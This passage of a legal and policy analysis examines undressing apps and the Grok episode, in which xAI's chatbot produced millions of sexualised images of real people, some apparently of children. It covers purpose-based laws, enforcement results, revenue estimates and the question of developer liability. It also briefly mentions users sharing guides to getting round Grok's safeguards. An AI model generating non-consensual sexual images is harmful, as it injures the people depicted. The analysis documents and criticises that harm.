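| Pricing | Customers pay per nude, or extra for sexual poses | Ordinary editors also sell credits |
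| Other uses | The app does nothing else of value | The operator can add a few token filters |

Advertising is often the most damaging evidence of an app's purpose. One site that San Francisco sued in 2024 told men they could use it to get a woman's nudes without the trouble of dating her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found the same tone across the market, with sites offering to undress "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends".

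Disclaimers are weak evidence in the operator's favour. Some of the undressing bots that ISD examined on Telegram had rules requiring the subject's consent or forbidding images of minors, but none appeared to have any way to enforce them.

### Four versions of the purpose test

England and Wales have the most detailed offence. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was for that use, so the prosecution need not prove what the operator intended.

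A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence could cover an add-on file for an image model as well as a finished app. Consent matters only to the defence, which requires the accused to prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make images without the subject's consent. Directors who agreed to the offence are liable along with the company, and British nationals and companies can commit it abroad. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the banned tools more loosely, as ones that can generate such images, but courts will apply the Act's narrower wording.

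A separate offence covers generators of child sexual abuse images and punishes possession as well as supply. In July 2026, the official text of *Child sexual abuse image-generators* showed the offence as not yet in force.

Texas has a much narrower rule. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes or CSAM. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the accused 60 days to fix the problem. California's AB 621, which took effect the same month, concerns services whose main purpose is making sexual deepfakes. It presumes that their operators knew the people shown had not consented, and it lets public prosecutors seek up to $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 for a malicious one. Australia's regulator can now issue removal and blocking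 notices against apps and sites "predominantly designed or used" to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

These differences matter in two awkward cases. In the first, a photo editor with a million monthly users has a hidden undressing feature. The operator mentions it only in a private chat group, and 20,000 people use it. In the second, an app without its own model passes customers' photographs to a general-purpose model, adds instructions and sells the results as nudes. No court appears to have decided either case, so the answers below are interpretations of the laws.

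| Law | Editor with a hidden feature | App reselling a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Probably covered, as the feature may itself be a "thing" | Covered |
| Texas | Probably not, as the editor has other uses | Covered, if the app counts as an AI system |
| California | Probably not | Covered |
| Australia | Probably not, at 2% of users | Covered |

A test based on an app's main or only purpose can miss apps like the editor. The 20,000 people who use it to undress others would be enough for a sizeable undressing service, but they make up only 2% of its users. An operator could exploit this by adding an undressing feature to a popular app. Under the English test, hiding the feature would count against the operator, since people seldom hide a feature they think is innocent.

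A ban based on purpose is easier to apply to the reseller, which wrote the instructions and the advertising. The reseller's purpose doesn't depend on who trained the model. The ban doesn't extend to the developer, which built the model for many uses. But if the developer learned what the reseller was selling and kept serving it, an English prosecutor could argue that the developer was now supplying access for that use.

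Narrow wording is also easier to defend under the US Constitution. When San Francisco won its first settlement, the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported that legal experts warned such cases could provoke First Amendment challenges. An operator whose only product is fake nudes of real people has a weaker free speech defense than the maker of a general image editor.

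### How the apps make money

According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Gibson and colleagues carried out the first systematic audit of these businesses in 2025, examining 20 sites that charged users to digitally undress people. The sites' features ranged from removing clothes to placing the person in sexual positions.

Most apps give away a few images and then sell credits or subscriptions. In ISD's 2026 survey, images bought with credits typically cost 10 to 50 cents each, bundles started at $9.99, and monthly subscriptions cost $10 to $20. Sites also pay commission to people who bring in customers. One site claims to have paid $2.6 million at rates of up to 40%, which would imply at least $6.5 million in sales, but Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* could not verify the claim.

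*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, by Lakatos and Mantzarlis, provides the only broad estimate of revenue, covering 85 sites. WIRED reported the estimate as up to $36 million a year, with an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. That is up to about 16 cents per visitor per month, which the sites could earn if one visitor in 60 bought a $9.99 bundle.

| Study | Sites | Visitors per month | Average per site |
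|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 2023 | 34 | 24 million | 706,000 |
| Lakatos and Mantzarlis, 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million | 218,000 |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2025–26 | 181 | 40.1 million | 222,000 |

The market appears to have more than doubled between the last two studies, mostly because the later one counted more sites. The average site drew almost the same number of visitors in both. ISD also included face-swap tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, so its total partly reflects what tools can be used for. If its sites also earned 16 cents per visitor, they would take in about $78 million a year, but that is probably too high because the sample contains so many general tools.

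The trend is clearer when the same kind of site is tracked over time. Ten leading undressing sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). Traffic was therefore roughly flat over those six months, more than a year after San Francisco sued.

Undressing tools are also sold as phone apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 102 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could undress women in photographs. Together they had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. At the stores' usual commission of 15% to 30%, Apple and Google would have earned between $18 million and $35 million. Many of these apps also do other things, so only part of that money came from undressing.

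### What enforcement achieved

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024 and later added more. The original 16 had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. Briver, the first company to settle, allegedly ran two sites. It accepted a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty, less than three months' revenue for an average site by the 2025 estimate.

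Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. It expected to win against at least three others because they had not responded, and it was still trying to serve one more. Eleven sites had shut down, "at least in California". The qualification matters because the San Francisco City Attorney's earlier count, in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, included both sites that were offline and sites that only blocked Californians.

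In June 2025, Meta sued a company called Joy Timeline, asking a Hong Kong court to stop it from advertising undressing apps on Facebook and Instagram. Advertisements for such apps continued to appear after the suit. From 10 September to late 2025, Indicator counted at least 9,156 more advertisements on Meta's platforms for 11 undressing tools, which brought its total for the year above 25,000.

In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, one of the companies San Francisco is suing, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages and another £5,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2025). Neither fine was for making sexual deepfakes. Itai Tech had blocked British visitors soon after the investigation began, and Ofcom took this into account when deciding how much to fine the company.

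Ofcom has not revealed whether Itai Tech paid its fine. Griffiths (2026) reported in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth over £7 million on 11 providers of all kinds, and that two providers had paid a total of £135,000, or about 2% of the amount. Blocking British visitors also protects a company that doesn't pay, because Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or access only while the site is breaking the rules. An unpaid fine alone is not grounds for such a request. Griffiths suggested changing this.

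The fine did little to make other sites comply. When ISD checked 181 sites in April 2026, 163 were open to British visitors, and only two of those verified that users were adults.

Australia's eSafety has had quicker results without imposing a penalty. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose undressing services drew about 100,000 Australian visitors a month (eSafety). The company blocked Australians by November, but the services later returned under new owners, with age checks. In 2026 eSafety ordered another heavily used service to add age checks within 14 days. According to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, that service and two related ones withdrew from Australia instead, and a fourth promised to comply after a similar order. By then, the seven services most popular with Australians had all withdrawn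 or taken steps to comply. Companies that defied the orders risked penalties of up to A$49.5 million and removal from search results.

These orders were about age checks, so a service can comply and still make fake nudes of adult women. Age checks should keep out many schoolboys, who cause much of the problem in Australian schools, but adult customers can still make fake nudes of the boys' teachers. Australia's new blocking notices address this gap because they are based on what a service is for.

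| Action | Penalty | Sites closed | Countries or states blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's suit | $100,000 in the first settlement | Some of 11 | California, for the rest |
| Meta's suit | None announced | None known | None known |
| California's AB 621 | None known | None known | None known |
| Texas's AI law | None known | None known | None known |
| English offence | No prosecution known | None known | None known |
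| Ofcom and Itai Tech | £55,000, payment unknown | No | United Kingdom |
| eSafety's 2025 case | None | No, services returned with age checks | Australia, temporarily |
| eSafety's 2026 orders | None | No | Australia, for three services |

The new laws in California, Texas and England have had less than a year to work, so their empty rows are not yet much evidence of whether they do. The older cases show that operators find it much cheaper to block one country than to close, and customers can often get around the block with software that disguises their location.

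### Would it work better to pressure the suppliers?

Many campaigners and some officials think governments should concentrate on the companies that undressing apps depend on, because the apps' operators are hard to find. In ISD's survey, 144 of the 181 domain registrations hid the owner's identity. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in Belize and England, including one at a home in Norwich, while its terms of service were governed by Estonian law.

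Suppliers are few and well known by comparison. Cloudflare provided delivery or protection against attacks for 104 of the 181 sites, and Vercel did the same for 28. ISD saw no sign that these companies knew what they were supporting. The sites are also less independent than they look. Among 28 sites that ISD examined closely, shared icons, addresses and contact details pointed to at least 12 groups of domains under common control.

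The app stores offer the best evidence that pressure on suppliers works. Apple and Google deleted most of the 102 apps after the Tech Transparency Project published its findings. ISD still found undressing apps in both stores in March 2026 by searching for common terms, but the same searches found none in June. Apple's warning over Grok showed that it has the same power over a general-purpose app.

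A month later, though, San Francisco identified 13 more apps in the two stores. Most advertised themselves as face-swapping tools, according to TechSpot, but investigators found that the apps could put a person's face on explicit images or generate fake nudes. The June searches could not find apps that avoided the usual words. A store that screens only names and descriptions can miss such apps, and so can a purpose test that relies on advertising.

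Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reported that Chiu gave Apple and Google 28 days to remove the 13 apps and cut ties with their developers. He accused the companies in letters of aiding and abetting illegal sales by hosting the apps, processing payments and taking a share. AB 621 supports this approach by presuming that a supplier is knowingly or recklessly helping a sexual deepfake service if it receives evidence that it is keeping the service running and does not stop within 30 days. Hosting companies also lose their exemption from the English offence if they learn that they are storing an undressing tool and don't promptly remove it.

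Other suppliers have less influence than their size suggests. Advertisements brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites in ISD's survey, and social media another 3.6%. Just over half of visits were direct, from people who typed the address or had saved it. Blocking all visits from advertisements and social media would at first have reduced traffic by about one visit in 16, and perhaps by more later, because some direct visitors must have first learned of the site from an advertisement. Search engines are a more promising target because they brought 25% of visits.

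Operators have prepared ways to get around payment companies' controls. ISD found sites whose "pay by card" button led to a cryptocurrency service, so a bank might not recognise what the customer was buying. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram's own currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. One site with over a million visitors a month recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

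Suppliers can also make mistakes that no court reviews. A store that receives a letter about 13 face-swapping apps can avoid all risk by removing every app of that type, including those people use for jokes and film editing. Suing an operator is slower, but the government must then prove what the app is for.

On balance, the evidence favours pressure on suppliers that control the only convenient way to reach customers, as an app store does on an iPhone. The evidence is weaker for hosting and payments, where replacements are easy to find. Nobody has compared how many images people made before and after pressure on suppliers or action against operators, and the two approaches often depend on each other. San Francisco traced the operators of its first ten sites partly by contacting search and payment companies, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.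 ISD expects operators to move quickly to another provider if a single company cuts them off, so the large providers would have to act together and keep doing so.

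## Grok: a general-purpose model produces the images at scale

Grok, xAI's chatbot, was built into the social network X, so it did not have to attract its own users as an undressing app does. At the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress or sexualise people in photographs, and its account posted the results publicly. Regulators in Europe, Asia and North America responded within weeks, but as of early December 2026 none appears to have fined X or xAI over the images.

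### Eleven days on X

X users can mention Grok's account in a reply to ask it a question or have it change a picture, and the account answers in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Elon Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

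Many of the requests were for images of women who had posted an ordinary photograph of themselves. Some were influencers or actresses, and others had no public profile. Users asked Grok to show the women in bikinis or sexual poses, with suggestive props, or covered in fluid. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that one user obtained a bikini image of a woman whom an immigration agent had just shot dead. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for CSAM, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

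Grok made and published each picture in a single reply. The requests coincided with high traffic on X and may have contributed to it. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### How many images, and how sure are the estimates?

The two main estimates come from the Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

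| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December – 8 January | 29 December – 8 January |
| All images from Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share that counted | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million, including 23,000 of children |

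The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI in its analysis and classified 12,995 of its 20,000 pictures as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of these, 101 appeared to show children.

A random sample makes it possible to work out how far chance could have shifted the result. If a share *p* of *n* sampled pictures counts as sexualised, the true share lies within this margin about 19 times out of 20:

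margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a proportion of 65% in a sample of 20,000, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, which puts the total between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate for children, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, is much less precise because it depends on only 101 pictures.

Classification errors could matter more than chance. Age is hard to judge from a picture, and wrongly marking one image in 1,000 as showing a sexualised child would account for 20 of the 101. CCDH also defined "sexualised" broadly, including anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would have covered Musk's picture of himself.

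The two totals differ mostly because they cover different groups of people. Newswav reported that CCDH's three million images included almost two million of women, which is close to the Times' figure for a slightly shorter period. Some other counts were further apart. The company Copyleaks found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it watched on 31 December, whereas CCDH's total works out at 190 a minute. According to TechSpot, the researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

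Neither main estimate shows how many images were unlawful. Both are based on what the images look like, which cannot establish whether the person shown consented. Images of people in ordinary swimwear fall outside the American definition of a forbidden image and probably outside the English one, so the number of illegal images could be far below three million. Some of the 23,000 images of children may also not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

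Even so, the volume was new. MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualised pictures of women a day, according to the Times, so it matched that number in a little over five hours. The videos were more explicit and took far more work to make, but Grok could produce so many pictures because each one took so little work.

### What xAI restricted

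On 8 January (9 January according to some outlets), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Futurism noted that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and that Grok's website still produced graphic images of real people for free.

X announced a broader restriction on 14 January. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and this applied to all users, wherever they lived. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that xAI also promised to stop Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal.

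A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still let users make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cited reports that the app continued to undress real people in images.

In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). People were also openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions. The images could have been made before June, so the finding is better evidence of xAI's failure to remove images than of how many Grok was still making.

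These were spot checks, and none measured what share of requests succeeded. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, may have better evidence. According to Digital Policy Alert, it announced a test of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. It does not appear to have published the results.

### One group of companies in three roles

Laws on sexual deepfakes generally assume that a user makes an image with one company's tool and posts it on another company's platform. In January 2026, xAI ran the chatbot on a model it had developed, and it also owned X. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, has since become the parent of both businesses.

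X put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson said that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences "as if they upload illegal content". In July xAI sued a user, alleging that they had bypassed Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

That position has some merit, because the user chooses the victim and knows, or ought to know, that she hasn't agreed. But this differs from uploading a finished picture, because the user typed an instruction, xAI's computers made the image, and an account that the company controlled published it. The Take It Down Act punishes people who knowingly publish a sexual deepfake, so a user could argue that he only requested one, and the company could argue that nobody on its staff knew of the particular picture. England's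 offence of requesting an image avoids part of this problem, but it came into force after the worst of the episode.

Takedown rules also fit this case poorly, because they assume that a platform first learns of an image from a report. The group of companies that ran the platform also ran Grok, so it could have refused the request before the image existed. The restrictions it introduced in January reduced the supply of images within days, whereas a victim's report would have removed one picture.

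A purpose ban would also have been hard to apply to Grok, because it writes computer code and answers questions as well as making pictures. In August 2025 xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, which a prosecutor could cite as evidence of what xAI intended the image generator for. But a mode for sexual content is not necessarily intended for making sexual images of people without their consent.

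In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the rules on illegal content in Britain's Online Safety Act cover a chatbot's pictures if users can share them with one another through the service or come across them through a search, but not if the chatbot creates them without searching the internet and shows them only to the person who asked. Ofcom could therefore investigate images that Grok's account posted on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. It could only consider whether that app needed age checks for pornography.

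### Where the official responses stand

Authorities have used very different laws against X and xAI, and few of them have to prove that a particular image was illegal.

| Who acted | Legal basis | What they must show | Position in early December 2026 | Sanction over Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | X failed to assess or limit the risk of illegal content, or to remove it quickly | Open, with a narrower scope since October | None |
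| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X failed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Open, no preliminary finding known | None |
| French investigating judges | Criminal law | Offences by the companies or individuals, including complicity | Judicial investigation since May | None |
| British data protection regulator | Data protection law | Unlawful use of personal data, or inadequate safeguards | No outcome known | None |
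| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | The company misled consumers | Lawsuits filed in November | None |
| California | State laws on sexual images and unfair business practices | xAI broke those laws | Demand to stop sent in January, no state lawsuit known | None |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Regulators' powers to restrict online services | No court finding needed | Access restored by early February | Temporary blocks |
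| Apple | App store rules | No court finding needed | Grok still available | Warning only |

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. It is examining whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content and took proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

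On 14 October Ofcom dropped the parts of the case about X's duties to protect children from harmful but legal content. It had found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age. The fault was unrelated to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had breached those duties and said it could return to them. The case about sexual deepfakes and CSAM continues. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and consider X's reply before it can impose a fine. It has promised another update before the end of the year.

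The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA). This law gives extra duties to "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. They must identify and take reasonable measures to reduce the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children or to people's mental health. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

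The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok's functions and took precautions against them before adding them, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). To win, it needs to prove that X's assessment or precautions were inadequate. It can fine a platform up to 6% of worldwide turnover and impose interim measures while a case is open. In January it also ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*.

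In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for matters unrelated to Grok, such as misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the U.S. Justice Department (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). That case took two years to reach a fine. The Commission took even longer to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which it announced on 3 December 2026 in proceedings opened in April 2024. At that pace, it would reach preliminary findings on Grok in September 2028.

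France has the only known criminal inquiry that names executives. Paris prosecutors began investigating X over its algorithm in January 2025 and added the Grok images a year later, after complaints from two members of parliament. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for questioning on 20 April. Musk did not appear, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

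In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step well short of a conviction. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) lists nine suspected offences. They include distributing sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented, and complicity in the possession and organised distribution of sexual images of minors. Complicity generally requires proof that the accused knowingly helped, which would be hard to establish if the evidence showed only weak safeguards. X denies wrongdoing, and Musk has called the search a "political attack".

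The French deepfake offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to BHRRC's *France*. Companies can be fined up to five times as much, or €300,000, which X could pay far more easily than a fine set as a percentage of its revenue. The offence is therefore a greater threat to X's executives personally than to the company.

Data protection law fills part of the gap that Ofcom described, because it applies to a company that processes someone's photograph even if nobody publishes the result. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining how they developed and deployed Grok and whether they had safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. Ireland's regulator, which supervises X for the European Union, opened an inquiry later that month. A woman whose portrait Grok altered in a private chat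 therefore has some protection, though a regulator still has to find out that it happened.

In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later demanded that xAI stop producing the images. In November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue SpaceX, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both states rely on consumer protection laws (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*) and accuse the company of intentionally using weak safeguards.

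The Virginia attorney general argues that millions of people in the state with X accounts "were misled by the company’s false reassurances" about the safety of their data and images. This argument depends mainly on whether the company's statements were true, so the state may not have to decide who "made" each picture. Virginia and Oregon want money and court orders, and have yet to prove their allegations, according to Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies*. Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026) reported SpaceX's reply that the users responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to bypass its safeguards. That defence would be stronger for Grok's app after January than for its X account in the first week of the year, when a one-line public request was often enough to get an image. Private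 plaintiffs have also sued, including the British MP Jess Asato.

Asian governments acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines within the week. All three restored access by early February after they received assurances about safeguards. Blocking a general-purpose chatbot also cuts off people who use it for homework or translation, so a long block is harder to justify than one against an undressing app.

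Apple also warned xAI in January that it could remove Grok from its app store unless the company improved its moderation. Apple was enforcing its own rules, so it did not need to show that anyone had broken the law. Losing access to iPhone users would have hurt xAI sooner than any fine. But the blocks, Apple's warning, the new investigations and the public outcry all came within a few weeks, so it is impossible to say which led xAI to restrict Grok.

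SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the documents for its stock-market listing, according to Clubic.

### Did European law already cover Grok?

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that Europe did not need a new law to deal with Grok. The article appeared on 3 December, a day after the European ban on undressing tools took effect, and describes the findings of a forthcoming study of X's risk reports.

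The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services and related systems. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and identified three variants of the chatbot. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it in its assessments. Yet none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. X also treated the protection of minors mainly as age checking in these reports, and in one it classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". On this argument, if X had assessed the chatbot properly, it should have seen the danger and taken precautions before January.

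Recent enforcement supports this reading of the duty. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission found the shopping platform Temu's risk assessment inadequate because it relied on general information about online retail rather than on Temu's own service. The Commission fined Temu €200 million. If a vague assessment can break the law, leaving out an image generator altogether looks worse. X had some warning, since 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in public replies. The Commission sent X questions about Grok that September, according to IT-Online.

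The DSA requires a separate assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on its risks. It would therefore be a weak defence for X to say that its annual reports could not have assessed the editing feature of 29 December because they came before it. X would have to argue that the feature did not meet the threshold, which is difficult to maintain after Grok produced more than four million images in nine days. The Commission, though, has to judge what X should have foreseen in December, before the launch.

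Vergnolle's argument is weaker for Grok's separate app and website. The DSA's systemic-risk duty applies to X because of X's size, and a court might decide that a chatbot with its own web address and users is a different service. Reporters found that sexual images remained easiest to make on the app and website after 14 January. The duty also does not cover undressing apps, which are far too small to count as very large platforms. Even if Vergnolle is right about Grok, a ban that covers services of any size is not redundant.

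Regulators also have to prove different things under the two kinds of law. Under the DSA, the Commission has to evaluate a company's reasoning and the adequacy of its precautions, and a platform with good lawyers can dispute both for years. Under a ban on the output, the regulator has the more direct task of showing that the system produces forbidden images. Vergnolle could fairly reply that a new ban will be just as slow if the same authorities hesitate to enforce it, particularly under pressure from Washington.

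Vergnolle treats the case as an easy test because it involves CSAM, "where the content’s illegality is least in doubt". She puts the number of such images at 23,000 or more, treating CCDH's estimate as a count of illegal pictures. The Commission can prove that X ignored a serious risk without an exact number, but it needs X's internal documents. Its order to preserve them expires at the end of December unless the Commission extends it.

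## Suing the model developer for its outputs

While regulators investigate Grok, women and teenagers shown in its images have sued xAI. A successful suit would compensate the victim, which a fine does not, and her lawyers can demand the company's internal documents during the case. But as of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable for a sexual deepfake that its model made at a user's request.

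### Whose act is the image?

When a man asks a chatbot to make a fake nude image of a colleague, he chooses the victim, but the model generates the image. Since a model can't be sued, any claim over its part has to be against the company that built it, which in Grok's case also runs it.

A developer would like the law to treat its model like a camera, whose manufacturer isn't liable for an unlawful photograph. Victims would prefer the law to treat the model like an illustrator working to order, who can be liable for a libellous cartoon along with the customer. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for three Tennessee teenagers, calls the generated picture "the model's own creation" because the user controls none of the steps after typing the request.

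A model developer differs from both an illustrator and a camera manufacturer. An illustrator knows what he is drawing, but a developer's model can fill a request that no employee has seen. The developer can still refuse particular requests if it runs the model on its own servers, whereas a camera manufacturer can't block a particular photograph.

Under American law, several people can be liable for the same injury, so for most claims a court doesn't have to choose between the user and the company. The choice matters most under statutes that require a defendant to have "knowingly" produced or disclosed an image, and under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

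### What a victim would have to prove

| Claim | What she must prove | Main difficulty against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use, and its design was a substantial cause of her injury | A model may not be a "product", and she may have no physical injury |
| Negligence | The company owed her a duty of care, took too little care and so caused her harm | A user's deliberate wrong came in between |
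| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole public shares, and harmed her in a distinct way | Many private injuries may not add up to a public one |
| Intimate image statutes | Usually, the defendant disclosed the image and knew, or recklessly ignored, that she had not consented | Nobody at the company knew of her or the picture |
| CSAM law | The image shows her as a minor, and the defendant knowingly produced, distributed or possessed it | The company may have known only of the general risk |

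To decide whether a product's design is defective, California courts ask whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The victim doesn't have to be the customer, since California has let injured bystanders sue manufacturers since 1969.

The best evidence of a defect is a safer design that competitors already use. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for women shown in Grok's images, compares Grok with image generators from Google and OpenAI. Those companies remove sexual material from their training data and use software to check each picture before the user sees it. The women allege that xAI didn't use such methods properly. They also quote Grok's published standing instructions, which gave the model "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions imposed some.

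It is less certain that a chatbot counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned a chatbot app's design. The parties later settled, so no jury decided the question.

**Negligence.** Judges often test whether a company took reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case, in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

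cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a filter would cost $5 million a year and prevent 1,000 injuries that each cause $20,000 in harm. It would prevent $20 million in expected harm, so a careful company would install it. If it would prevent only 100 injuries, or $2 million in expected harm, leaving it out would not be negligent.

xAI's restrictions in January 2026 suggest that effective precautions were available. But federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove fault, because companies might otherwise put off making repairs. The women could still use the restrictions to show that a safer design was feasible, if xAI denied it.

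**CSAM law.** Masha's Law, a federal statute, lets people sue over CSAM offences committed against them as minors and recover at least $150,000 each. The Tennessee teenagers suing xAI estimate that their class includes thousands of people, and every thousand successful claims would cost xAI at least $150 million. They have to prove that xAI acted knowingly and that the images meet the legal definition of CSAM, which not all nude images do.

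The teenagers argue that xAI knew people were using Grok to make such images. The company could reply that knowing of a general risk is different from knowing of a particular picture. In a 2026 case about scam advertisements, described below, a judge rejected Meta's similar argument that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticises the judge's discussion of when a machine "knows" something as too superficial.

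### Does Section 230 protect a model's output?

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A developer's immunity therefore depends on whether somebody else provided the picture.

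The argument for immunity runs as follows:

1. Grok is an online service, and the victim wants to hold xAI liable for what it published.
2. The user supplied everything that made the picture wrongful, namely the victim's photograph and the instruction to sexualise it.
3. Grok applies the same process to every request, lawful or not, so it is a neutral tool.
4. The picture is therefore information that the user provided, and xAI is immune.

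The argument against immunity starts from the definition:

1. Information can have more than one provider, because the definition includes anyone partly responsible for creating it.
2. The user provided a lawful photograph and a sentence, neither of which is a sexual deepfake.
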